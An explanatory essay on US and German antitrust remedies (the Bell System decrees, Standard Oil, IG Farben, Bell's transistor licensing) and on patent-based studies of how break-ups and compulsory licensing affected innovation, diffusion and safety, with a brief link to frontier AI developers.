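# Antitrust remedies in concentrated technology industries and their effects on safety, from Bell and IBM to frontier AI

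## What antitrust remedies order, and how they can affect safety

An antitrust remedy is an order that ends a monopoly or stops the practices by which a firm gained or kept one. American courts and officials have used such orders on technology companies for more than a century. They have broken firms up, kept them out of neighbouring businesses, made them license their patents, and required them to connect or serve their rivals. *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* (Scherer, 2018) reviews seven major American cases, including those against Standard Oil, AT&T, Xerox, IBM and Microsoft.

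Most of these orders give more firms access to a technology or to its customers. That looks like an almost pure gain for telephones and photocopiers, but less clearly so for a technology that can cause serious accidents or help an attacker. This is why the old cases matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of them unlawfully monopolised its market, a court could order the remedies that earlier courts imposed on the telephone company. The telephone case is also the best introduction to those remedies, because the government applied nearly all of them to that one firm.

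### Monopolisation, and how a case ends

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, makes it unlawful to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize," trade or commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, explains in its *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct* that a firm may have a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively to get there. It breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods, and a key question for the courts is whether it had a legitimate business reason for what it did. For example, a company may legally win every customer with a better product, but it may break the law if it owns the only wire into a customer's house and refuses to connect a rival's calls to it.

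If the government wins an antitrust suit, the judge sets the remedy. If the two sides settle instead, their agreement becomes a consent decree once a court approves it, and the court can enforce it like any other order. Since 1974 the Tunney Act has governed that approval. The act (*15 USC 16*) requires the Justice Department to publish the proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, with a statement of the alleged violation, the expected effect on competition and the alternatives it considered. Anyone may comment, and the department must respond. The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest, and must consider its effect on "the public generally" as well as on competition. The statute does not mention safety, but a judge could consider it under that phrase. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, used the comment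 stage to brief the court on the standard of review in the government's case against the ticketing company Live Nation.

### The kinds of remedy

Structural remedies change what a firm owns or which businesses it may be in. The best known is divestiture, the forced sale or spinning off of a business or a shareholding, as in the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, describe how Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport to shut out rival refiners. Break-ups are rare, and by their account the telephone monopoly is the only one the United States has broken up under section 2 in the past hundred years. The other structural remedy is a ban on entering other businesses, such as the one that confined AT&T to regulated communications from 1956.

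Conduct remedies set rules for how a firm behaves without breaking it up, and a monitor usually oversees compliance. A compulsory licence lets others use the firm's patents, code or other protected assets, free or for a set fee. The 1956 decree, for example, gave most applicants free use of Bell's existing patents. A common-carrier duty requires a firm to serve every customer who asks, on reasonable and equal terms, as local telephone companies had to serve all long-distance carriers after 1984. An interoperability duty requires a firm to let rivals' products work with its own. AT&T accepted an early one in the 1913 Kingsbury Commitment, when it promised the government it would connect independent telephone exchanges through its network (Kauper 2009, *The AT&T Case*).

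A data-sharing duty makes a firm hand over information that it holds. The 1956 decree also included one, for manufacturing drawings, and in 2025 a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. This matters for safety because drawings and datasets can reveal things that outsiders did not know, whereas a patent licence only gives permission to use what the patent has already made public.

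### The Bell decrees of 1956 and 1982

The Bell System was the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). Its operating companies ran the lines into homes and offices, its Long Lines department carried calls between cities, its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 Bell owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, and Western Electric had more than 90% of the market for telephone equipment. The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival manufacturer had almost nobody to sell to.

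The Justice Department sued on 14 January 1949. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers, make AT&T buy equipment by competitive bidding, and force Bell to license its patents at reasonable royalties. The department obtained patent licensing on better terms than it had asked for, but no divestiture.

The Defense Department strongly influenced this outcome. Bell did a great deal of military research and ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1953 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, sent the Attorney General a letter urging him to end the case without a break-up, arguing that losing Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" behind critical defence projects. Harold Greene, the judge in the second Bell case, noted in his August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American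 Telephone & Telegraph Co* that AT&T had written the letter itself. He also quoted a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, according to which the Attorney General suggested that the company could find practices to give up with "no real injury" to its business.

A federal judge in New Jersey approved the decree on 24 January 1956 after a brief hearing. Western Electric later printed the full text in a company handbook, and the terms are more particular than most summaries suggest:

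- Bell had to license every patent issued before the decree, free of royalties, to any applicant except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had cross-licensing agreements with it. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell had previously charged between 1% and 6% of the net sales price.
- Later patents were available at reasonable royalties. If the two sides could not agree within 90 days, either could ask the court to set the rate, and Bell had to show that its own figure was reasonable. Applicants in turn had to license their telecommunications patents to Bell for a reasonable fee.
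- Bell had to give its US licensees manufacturing drawings and specifications for the equipment they were licensed to make, at a reasonable charge.
- AT&T could engage in no business except regulated communications services, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used. There were exceptions for government work, telephone directories and, oddly, the artificial larynx.

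The licensing terms stayed in use for decades. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), a federal district judge in New Jersey recalled that an applicant had recently asked the court to set interim rates and then reasonable royalties for some circuit patents.

Critics objected to the decree for opposite reasons. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives called it "devoid of merit" in 1959 because AT&T still owned Western Electric and bought from it. Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1972 to 1976, thought the ban on other businesses was itself anticompetitive. It kept AT&T out of computers, and he wondered whether the government would have needed its later case against IBM if AT&T had been free to compete there. Both complaints can be right, because the decree left the telephone monopoly alone and kept a strong potential entrant out of neighboring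 markets.

Kauper's division filed the second suit on 20 November 1974. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, Bell then had more than a million employees, more than 85% of local telephone service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market. The government made three main charges, all about conduct that Bell's control of the local lines made possible: Bell had refused to connect competing long-distance carriers such as MCI to its local networks, it had refused to connect equipment that Western Electric had not made, and its operating companies had steered purchases to Western Electric.

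The trial opened in January 1981. The government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250, and the case was within weeks of its end when the parties announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. The parties argued that the Tunney Act did not apply because they were only modifying the 1956 decree. Judge Greene said this reasoning "may most charitably be described as disingenuous". He considered more than 600 public comments and approved the settlement on condition that the parties accept his changes.

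Under the new decree, AT&T gave up the local telephone business of its 22 operating companies and kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies had to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's, in stages between September 1984 and September 1986. They could not carry long-distance calls themselves, sell information services or manufacture equipment. The decree freed AT&T from the 1956 restrictions and licensing duties, so it could sell computers, but Greene barred it from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

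Some of the decree's terms were meant to keep telephone service running. Until September 1987, AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories had to supply the local companies with research, manufacturing and support on a priority basis. The local companies also had to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The decree did not set the number of successor companies. In the reorganisation, the local companies became seven regional firms, which separated from AT&T on 1 January 1984, more than nine years after the government sued. Scherer concludes that courts are perfectly able to weigh innovation against monopoly in such cases but have typically taken far too long to do so.

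Greene's reasons for preferring a break-up to a conduct remedy apply well beyond telephones. He wrote that AT&T had tended to move from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators stopped each one, so no injunction could be both specific enough to enforce and broad enough to cover the next practice. Two former heads of the responsible bureau at the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator, had testified that the agency had never been able to control the company. A court that tried would have to build a similar bureau of its own. In practice, though, a large divestiture comes with conduct remedies. Kauper also disliked regulatory decrees, but he concedes that Greene ended up regulating parts of the business anyway, because equal access was a conduct duty that someone had to police.

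### Innovation, diffusion and safety

These decrees can affect three separate outcomes, the first two of which are innovation and diffusion. Innovation is the creation of new technology. Economists usually measure it by counting patents, which Watzinger and Schnitzer admit is noisy, since a patent shows that someone disclosed a new invention, not that anyone sold it. Diffusion is the spread of existing technology to more firms, users and countries. A company that builds radios under a Bell licence and patents nothing adds to diffusion, but its contribution does not appear in patent counts.

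Safety here covers service reliability, accidents, security against attack, and proliferation, meaning the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it. A single order can improve some of these and worsen others. Requiring a telephone company to connect to its rivals may give callers a backup route when one network fails, but it also gives intruders another way in. The diffusion of a technology can also be proliferation, depending on who receives it and what the technology can do.

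The 1956 decree required Bell to share both patents and drawings, but it put more limits on the drawings. Any applicant could license the patents and, on request, receive immunity from suit under Bell's corresponding foreign patents. The drawings went only to licensees who lived in the United States and were free of foreign control. Bell could require recipients to keep them confidential, and any government department could restrict the transfer for reasons of national security. This was an early safety exception, a clause that permits refusal where disclosure would be dangerous. The decree probably treated the drawings differently because the patents were already public, while the drawings contained some of the practical know-how that patents leave out.

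There are six main routes by which a remedy can change safety:

- It can put more hands on the technology. This is the main effect of compulsory licences and data sharing. Some of the new users will be careless and a few may be hostile. How much that matters depends on what was stopping them before. If patents were the obstacle, a licence removes it; if they lacked know-how or money, a licence alone changes little.
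- It can put pressure on safety budgets. Regulators set Bell's prices to allow it a return on its investment, so it could recover the cost of a sturdier network from its customers. A firm with rivals has to wonder whether customers will pay for that. The pressure can also favour safety where customers notice bad service and leave. Greene expected the separated local companies to keep upgrading their networks, because better connections would bring them more revenue from other carriers.
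- It can remove the single responsible manager. One integrated firm can test a change from end to end and knows who must fix a fault. After a divestiture, a fault at the boundary between two companies may belong to neither. Wilson's letter made this argument in 1953, and the single point of contact in the 1982 decree preserved a little of the old arrangement.
- It can create more points of attack, because every connection that a firm must open to outsiders is one that it has to defend. Firms also have a motive to exaggerate this. AT&T insisted that customers put a protective device between its network and other makers' equipment, and at trial it could not prove any actual harm from the end of that rule.
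- It can leave fewer single points of failure. When several companies run separate networks, a fault or an attack in one of them spares the others. The networks have to be really separate for this to work, and AT&T's early competitors used its lines to complete their routes through thinly populated areas. A break in one of those lines would have cut off both companies' customers.
- It can bring more outside scrutiny. The regulators told Kauper that the only people who fully understood AT&T were its own employees. The lawsuit put many thousands of its documents before a court, and the 1982 decree let the Justice Department inspect records and interview staff. Rivals who connect to a system, or build from its designs, also find faults that its owner missed or kept quiet about. But antitrust inspectors go in to look for favouritism towards the firm's own products, and they may have neither the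 training nor the authority to deal with a weak safeguard when they find one.

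## Innovation after forced licensing and break-ups: the patent studies

Innovation is the best-measured outcome, because patent offices have kept dated, classified records of inventions for more than a century. Economists have used those records to study forced licensing of German chemical patents after the First World War and of Bell's patents in 1956. They have also studied the break-ups of Standard Oil in 1911, the German chemical company IG Farben in 1952 and Bell in 1984. In all five cases, patenting rose in the affected fields relative to similar fields. The evidence that the remedy caused the increase is much stronger in some cases than in others.

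### Finding a comparison

A patent has a filing date, a technical classification and a list of the earlier patents it builds on. Counting patents by year and field gives a rough measure of how much people are inventing. If a radio company's patent cites a Bell patent, the company has probably used Bell's technology to make something new, which economists call follow-on innovation. Citations also help identify important patents, such as the 10% in each field and year that later inventors cite most.

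None of these counts means much alone. Telecommunications patenting might have grown in the 1980s without any break-up, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the affected fields and subtracts the change in similar, unaffected fields over the same years:

effect = (affected fields after − affected fields before) − (comparison fields after − comparison fields before)

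Suppose the affected fields go from 100 patents a year to 150, and the comparison fields from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 50 minus 30, or 20 patents a year. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that raised patenting equally in both groups, such as an economic boom. The estimate is valid only if patenting would have grown equally in both groups without the remedy. Researchers can't check that directly. They can only check whether it grew equally in both groups before the remedy.

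If a remedy affects particular patents, as a licensing order does, researchers can match each patent to other companies' patents with the same characteristics and compare later citations. Estimating the effect on a single company is harder because there may be no other company like it. Researchers can instead use the synthetic control method, which compares the company with a weighted average of several others. They choose the weights that best reproduce the company's record before the remedy, and any later gap between the company and the average is the estimated effect.

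### The 1984 break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer used difference-in-differences and synthetic control to study Bell. The Patent Office sorts patents into subclasses, such as the transmission of digital information, and divides each subclass into narrower groups. They counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, the decade before the government sued, and compared each telecommunications group with the other groups in the same subclass. Within digital transmission, for example, data switching networks (22 Bell patents) counted as telecommunications, and cryptography (one Bell patent) was a comparison group. The full sample had 232 telecommunications groups and 6,144 comparison groups across 75 subclasses.

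The two sets moved together through the 1970s and began to diverge after the parties announced the settlement in January 1982. From 1982 to 1990, the affected part of each subclass produced on average 14.2 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, a rise of 19.0% (95% confidence interval 7.0% to 31.1%). Across 75 subclasses, that is 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all US patents granted to American inventors at the time.

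Bell's own patenting fell. After 1981, its successor companies together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell (49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric), a loss equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. The increase of 1,065 already includes this decline because it covers every American inventor, so subtracting the 107 would count the decline twice. Without Bell's patents, the rise was slightly larger, at 14.5 patents per subclass, or 20.8%.

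The figure of 107 may also be too high. Multiplying the gap between 14.5 and 14.2 by 75 subclasses would put Bell's loss in telecommunications at only about 20 patents a year, relative to neighbouring fields. The government also dropped its antitrust case against IBM the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, Bell would look worse by comparison.

While Bell's total fell, its count of heavily cited patents rose. The successor companies filed 15.8 more of these a year than a second synthetic Bell, built mostly from General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, against an earlier average of 42.5. As the paper notes, this count can be inflated when other firms file more telecommunications patents, because there are then more patents that might cite Bell's. The paper also ranks patents by how the owner's share price moved when the patent came out. By that measure, Bell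 had about 22 fewer top patents a year than its synthetic counterpart. But share prices can understate the quality of an invention, because competition makes a patent worth less to its owner even when the invention is just as good. It seems reasonable to conclude that Bell's best work held up, though the evidence that it improved is weaker.

Most of the increase in inventing came from firms that already knew the field. Companies that had patented before 1981 accounted for 63% of it, and companies already active in the same subclass accounted for 51%. These companies could already invent telephone equipment, and now they could also sell it. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

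The new patents also covered a wider range of technologies. The Patent Office divides each group into subgroups, and the number of subgroups that received at least one patent in a given year rose relative to the comparison fields, by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents and by 7.0% including them. New patents in the affected fields cited Bell's work about a quarter less often.

This fits the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist has little reason to invent things that would replace its own products. Schnitzer and Watzinger give examples in an article for general readers. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but Bell's managers kept it from the public because they feared it would reduce demand for telephone calls. Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies.

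### Could something else explain the rise?

Firms facing new competitors may patent inventions they would previously have left unpatented. The United States also set up a specialised appeals court for patent cases in 1982, which may have made patents more valuable. The court covered every field, so it would distort the comparison only if telecommunications firms responded to it more than others did.

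Research spending is a better test, because a change in filing habits alone would not change it. Watzinger and Schnitzer followed 78 companies outside the Bell System. After 1981, research spending per telecommunications company rose by 46% relative to other electronics and communications companies, and from about 4% of sales to about 6%. These results are less solid than the patent counts. The confidence interval for the average increase in dollars includes zero. The interval for research as a share of sales also narrowly includes zero when each company is compared with its own past, although a larger sample of 619 companies shows a clear rise in that share. The spending data make it likely that firms were inventing more, not only filing more patents.

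Deregulation is harder to rule out. New federal rules for data services, known as Computer II, took effect in 1980, and in 1981 the Supreme Court allowed patents on some software. Excluding software and data patents, the estimated rise is still 16.1%, with an interval from 2.4% to 29.8%. The rise was also largest in the subclasses where foreign telephone companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and NTT patented most, as one would expect if the cause lay in telecommunications.

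But the decree combined the break-up with the equal-access duty and AT&T's freedom to enter other businesses. Watzinger and Schnitzer argue that the break-up achieved what decades of conduct rules had not, and the timing supports them. Their data cannot show how much of the gain an enforced equal-access duty alone would have produced.

The choice of comparison fields adds some uncertainty in both directions. Packet routing and network traffic control are communications technologies, but they were in the comparison group because Bell had no patents in them before 1975. The true effect was larger than 19% if the break-up stimulated those fields too, and smaller if companies moved engineers out of the comparison fields to work on telephone equipment.

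### The 1956 licences

The 1956 decree required Bell to license its patents but let it keep control of what its local companies bought. In the published version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to exactly matched patents owned by others. They found a lasting increase in follow-on innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reproduces the main chart, which covers patents published before 1949, the year of the lawsuit. Citations to Bell's patents and to the matched patents followed the same path until 1956. Bell's patents were then cited more, until the two lines met again in about 1960 or 1961, roughly when the Bell patents expired. The timing is good evidence that the free licences caused the extra citations, because a licence is worth nothing once the patent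 has expired and anyone may use the invention. By a rough calculation, the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

The size of the effect is less settled than its direction. In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the rise in citations at 17% over five years, or about 1,000 citations. Another working version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, reports a rise of only 7% in citations and a 17% rise in the number of new patents in the affected subclasses. The 2017 paper also found that patenting in fields with licensed Bell patents rose by 25% in five years, relative to similar fields without them, and kept growing after that. The fields that the old Bell patents had opened up therefore stayed larger even after other companies stopped citing those patents unusually often.

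Follow-on innovation by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. Young and small companies and individuals together produced more than two-thirds of the increase. Large companies probably gained less because they had found it easier to make licensing deals with Bell before 1956. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but this decline was smaller than the increase elsewhere. The result does not depend on the transistor patents, which Bell had already licensed widely from 1952.

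About 42% of the licensed patents related to telecommunications, where Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on innovation. They attribute this to Bell being its own customer, which meant that a small manufacturer could use Bell's inventions for free and still have no way to sell a telephone. In other industries, Bell held patents but sold nothing, so the patents were the main obstacle and licensing removed it.

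Free licensing of Bell's patents did not increase innovation in telephone equipment while Bell controlled the buyers, but patenting rose sharply after the 1984 break-up ended that control. This contrast is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone designing a remedy.

Watzinger and colleagues treat the decree as a clean test of licensing because it did not change Bell's ownership. The test may be slightly less clean than they suggest, because the decree also barred Bell from other industries. A start-up outside telecommunications that built on a Bell patent knew that Bell would never compete with it, and some of the gain in those industries may have come from that guarantee. Other research on removing patent rights also points to large differences between industries. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 50% rise in follow-on innovation after courts invalidated patents, but no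 effect for patents on genes.

### Oil and chemicals

Watzinger and Schnitzer also applied their method to Standard Oil, which a court had split into 34 companies. Patenting in oil-related fields rose by 14.9% relative to other fields in the same classes, with an interval from 5.3% to 24.6%. Patenting in the two groups of fields had moved together from 1895 to 1912 and diverged from 1913. They argue that an unrelated shock is unlikely to have followed both break-ups.

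The Standard Oil result deserves less weight than the Bell one, mainly because of how the study identified oil-related fields. Patent records from before 1910 rarely name the owner, so the study could not look up Standard Oil's own patents. Instead, it counted a field as oil-related if at least one patent from 1931 to 1940 had "oil" in its title or owner's name. A field that grew quickly after 1911 had more patents in the 1930s, and so was more likely to include such a patent. That could produce some apparent effect even if the break-up had none. The spread of the motor car in the same years would also have encouraged inventors to work on petroleum.

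The break-up of IG Farben is better evidence of what happens when a break-up creates direct competitors, because the Bell and Standard Oil orders mainly separated a bottleneck, such as local lines or pipelines, from the businesses that needed it. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied the Allies' division of IG Farben into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller businesses, largely along the borders of their occupation zones. IG Farben had held 5.8% of all patents by German inventors and up to 16.5% in chemistry. The Allies broke it up because of its role in the German war economy, not because competition seemed especially likely to help in its industry.

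Poege calculated how much the break-up would have reduced concentration in each chemical field if it had happened before the war, and compared fields with large and small reductions. He digitised more than 1.2 million German patents to do this, according to his article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups before 1952. Afterwards it rose strongly in the fields where the break-up had reduced concentration most, and the main contributors were German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. The successor companies also patented more than a synthetic control.

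Poege's results on patent quality are mixed but believable. The number of patents jumped immediately and their average quality dropped, so firms probably filed some weaker patents at first. Quality recovered within a few years, and the quality-weighted count rose steadily. It is hard to isolate one cause in post-war Germany, though Poege controlled for bomb damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of the country. He also thinks the spread of ideas from the successor companies to other firms mattered more than the end of exclusionary conduct, which differs from the explanation for Bell.

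In the last case, a wartime confiscation, the US government licensed German-owned patents to American firms under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, applied difference-in-differences to nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that licensing raised domestic invention by 20%.

According to a research summary from the Cato Institute, the German firms whose patents the United States had licensed went on to apply for 0.42 more patents a year in the affected fields than other German firms did, compared with an earlier average of 0.46. The increase was greatest where there had been little competition. However, these firms could reasonably regard the confiscation as a one-off consequence of losing a war. A company that expected to lose its patents to a new licensing order every decade might be less willing to invent.

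### Bell Labs and the case for large laboratories

Watzinger and Schnitzer think the many people who feared in 1984 that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs were mistaken. On the day the companies separated, the *New York Times* warned that the laboratories might lose funds and turn from long-term research to short-term product development. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science. *Fortune* reported in 1989 that AT&T had raised its research and development budget from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion since the break-up, and that basic research still received about a tenth of the laboratories' budget. The laboratories' president estimated that they were turning ideas into products about 30% faster.

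This shows that Bell Labs did well for several years, but it is weak evidence about the long run. The count of prizes starts two years before the separation, and prize-winning research often takes many years, so some of the counted work probably reflects commitments that Bell made as a monopoly. The patent data stop in 1990, six years before AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, along with most of the laboratories.

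Critics of the break-up can argue that only a regulated monopoly could charge its telephone customers for open-ended research, and that the damage took a decade to appear. Defenders of the break-up can answer that no court ordered the 1996 split, and that large companies generally did less science in these decades. The patent studies cannot settle this because none estimates what Bell Labs would have done in the 1990s under the old monopoly.

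There is also direct evidence that size can help innovation. *Factories of Ideas* (Creanza, 2025) studies the merger wave of 1895 to 1904, when more than 2,600 American firms combined. Court rulings had made cartels illegal but left mergers legal, so companies merged mainly to keep prices up rather than to improve their research. Even so, merged firms that already held patents later produced about six times as many breakthrough patents, meaning ones that were both novel and influential.

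Creanza estimates that the mergers raised breakthroughs across whole fields of technology by 13% between 1905 and 1940. Breakthroughs rose by 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, but fell by nearly 7% in other fields. Much of the benefit came through corporate research laboratories, which merged firms were more likely to set up.

Creanza's and Poege's results seem contradictory, since both studies cover chemistry. One possible explanation is that most firms in 1900 had no laboratory and needed to grow before they could support one. IG Farben already had at least 25 laboratories across Germany, so each large successor inherited working research units. The 1982 settlement also left Bell Labs with AT&T. These break-ups are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a court divided a single central laboratory.

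### What patent counts leave out

None of these studies measures safety. A patent count treats a new drug and a new explosive equally, and IG Farben was a leading producer of both. The Bell studies have no data on outages, accidents or break-ins. The study of the 1984 break-up included cryptography and network security among its comparison fields, so an increase in security inventions afterwards would have made the measured effect smaller.

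The studies contain some evidence about who ended up with the technology. When Watzinger and Schnitzer added foreign inventors to the 1984 data, Americans accounted for 49% of the total increase in patents and Japanese inventors for 41%. Much of the foreign increase may come from firms patenting existing products in a market that had just opened to them, so Watzinger and Schnitzer left foreign inventors out of their main estimate. The 41% is therefore not a measure of American know-how moving to Japan, but a remedy meant to help domestic rivals clearly helped foreign ones as well. By 1988 the United States had a $2.6 billion trade deficit in telecommunications equipment, compared with a $1.1 billion surplus ten years earlier.

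## How the transistor spread once Bell licensed it

The history of the transistor is a better guide than patent counts to whether recipients of a technology could make it, because Bell sold the patent licence and the training together. A transistor switches or amplifies electric current. It replaced the vacuum tube, which was bigger, used more power and often burned out. It also had obvious uses in military radios and weapons. Bell Laboratories built the first one in December 1947, and thirteen months later the government filed the suit that ended in the 1956 decree. Bell began offering transistor licences in late 1951, more than four years before the decree made the existing patents free. The programme was voluntary, but Bell started it while the Justice Department was asking a court to break the company up.

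### The armed forces and secrecy

Bell showed the transistor to a group of military officers on 23 June 1948. According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), which misdates the meeting to 1949, Bell's managers deliberately did not ask for permission to publish, leaving it to the armed forces to request secrecy. Some officers wanted to keep the device secret until they understood it better, but nobody made the request, and Bell held its press conference on 30 June.

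EBSCO's *Sony Develops the Pocket-Sized Transistor Radio* instead says the government had to lift a "secret classification" on semiconductor research before companies could use it commercially. The two accounts may be about different work, because the government had placed secrecy orders on some of Bell's semiconductor patents during the Second World War, well before the transistor.

The Korean War revived the question of whether to keep the transistor secret. According to Burgess's (2011) history of Texas Instruments, the military favoured secrecy while the Justice Department demanded openness. The military eventually agreed to let Bell license the transistor to companies in any NATO country.

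### What Bell sold

Bell held two meetings on the transistor. About 300 people from Bell, the armed forces and military contractors attended the first, in September 1951. According to EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, only US citizens and people with military clearance could go, and the sessions covered the physics and performance of transistors. The second meeting, in April 1952, taught paying licensees how to make them. Bell's own history, which EEJournal quotes, counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees, who spent six days at the laboratories and two at the transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Other accounts say the meeting lasted nine days.

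Bell charged $25,000 in advance for a licence and credited it against later royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's net selling price in 1950, and Bell cut it to 2% in 1953. Hearing-aid makers paid nothing, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work for deaf people. Bell also published the symposium material in a manual that engineers called "Mother Bell's Cookbook", and a commercial publisher released a revised edition in 1958.

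Bell had two reasons to license the transistor generously. Mervin Kelly, who ran the laboratories, wanted to show before the lawsuit ended that Bell shared its inventions willingly (PBS 1999). Jack Morton, who led the development work, argued that Bell would gain from other companies' improvements, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. It is hard to say how much each reason counted. Some of the evidence for Morton's argument comes from internal memos written about ten years later, when everyone knew that the programme had worked.

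### The jump in follow-on patents

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, tried to measure the programme's effects. They collected the patents of the Bell researchers who had worked on the transistor and left out 27 that wartime secrecy orders had delayed. They matched 72 of the rest to 2,287 patents with other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952.

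The transistor patents and the comparison group were cited at similar rates until the 1952 symposium, after which citations to the transistor patents jumped. From 1953 until the patents expired, other companies' yearly citations to them rose by about 135% of the comparison group's average. The free licences of 1956 raised citations to Bell's other patents much less. Citations to the transistor patents also rose in technical fields other than their own, where the 1956 licences had no clear effect.

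One objection to this comparison is that no other invention matches the transistor. The most-cited patent in the comparison group was for an RCA television apparatus, which was important but had far fewer uses. Engineers might have rushed to build on the transistor in the 1950s whatever Bell charged to license it, especially once the more practical junction transistor arrived in 1951.

Nagler and colleagues answer with a second test, which compares different groups of inventors citing the same Bell patents. Citations rose strongly from outside telecommunications, but not much from within it, where Bell still controlled the buyers, or from IBM, RCA and General Electric, which already had cross-licences. This is some evidence that the licensing mattered, because a general rush to the transistor should have raised citations from those three companies too. But three companies could never have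 added as many citations as the rest of American industry, and junction transistors may have been more useful in radios and computers than in telephone exchanges. The programme very probably had a large effect, but the 135% estimate may overstate it.

The study also cannot show whether licensing produced more inventions or only earlier ones. The difference matters a good deal for economic growth but less for proliferation, because export controls and secrecy are usually meant only to delay it.

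The evidence supports the claim that removing a small remaining royalty made little difference once companies could get a licence on standard terms. Nagler and colleagues go further and conclude that lower royalties added nothing, mainly because citations did not rise again when the 1956 decree cut the rate from 2% to zero. However, the larger cut, from 5% to 2%, came in 1953, the first year the study counts as affected by the licences, so any effect it had is included in the earlier jump in citations.

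### Licence or training?

The symposium was meant to teach know-how that a patent licence does not include, such as how to grow a germanium crystal. To separate the effect of the symposium from that of the licences, Nagler and colleagues obtained the lists of attendees and first licensees from AT&T's archives and split the citations by who made them. The last column below divides each group's increase by the total, and the groups overlap.

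| Companies citing the transistor patents | Rise in citations | Share of the total increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attended a symposium in 1951 or 1952 | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 99% | 67% |
| Held one of the first licences | 925% | 20% |
| Neither attended nor held a first licence | 112% | 60% |

The companies that Bell trained increased their follow-on inventing far more than other companies did. But they were also the most eager to work on transistors, so they would probably have increased it more even without the training. Most of the total increase came from companies that Bell had not trained. Nagler and colleagues infer that follow-on invention did not require training, and that the patents and Bell's books were enough for many inventors.

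The last row has another explanation. An engineer can design a new radio circuit around a transistor, and cite Bell's patent, without being able to make the transistor. Other companies could buy transistors once Bell's licensees were selling them. Texas Instruments sent engineers to explain the circuits to its customers, because almost nobody outside the manufacturers knew how to use transistors. Some of the untrained companies were probably learning from suppliers in this way, and some may have bought licences later, which the study could not trace. So the 60% does not measure the effect of a licence alone.

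The study's own estimates imply a rise of about 94% for young and small companies, below the 135% average, even though it reports that they gained slightly more than others relative to their starting level. Former Bell employees and their collaborators contributed none of the increase, so the technology clearly spread beyond people connected to Bell, though not mainly to start-ups.

### Learning to make transistors

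Manufacturers needed technical data as well as a licence, and Texas Instruments had trouble getting either. According to Burgess, the company, then called Geophysical Service, wrote to Bell for technical data within weeks of the 1948 announcement. Bell referred it to a physics journal and later sent two sample transistors. When the company pressed for a licence in 1951, Western Electric replied, "This business is not for you." The company got a licence only when Bell opened the programme to anyone who would pay the advance.

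At Bell's April 1952 symposium for transistor licensees, Texas Instruments engineer Boyd Cornelison saw Bell's machine for pulling crystals out of molten germanium, and he sketched it in his hotel room that night. Texas Instruments grew its first crystal in June, using the last of two seed crystals that Bell had supplied, and made its first transistors by August. Late that year it hired Gordon Teal, Bell's expert on crystal growing. It introduced its first junction transistors in November 1953, nineteen months after the symposium.

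Other companies found the training less useful. An RCA manager complained that Bell had given the visitors so much theory that they became too tired to listen. At General Electric, John Saby, who had invented a type of junction transistor himself, complained that Teal's papers left out many of the details needed to grow the crystals. If Saby could not work from the published papers, a company with no semiconductor experience had little chance. Passing on this knowledge was difficult even within one company. Choi's *Between Research and Production* describes communication between laboratory and factory as a problem at RCA.

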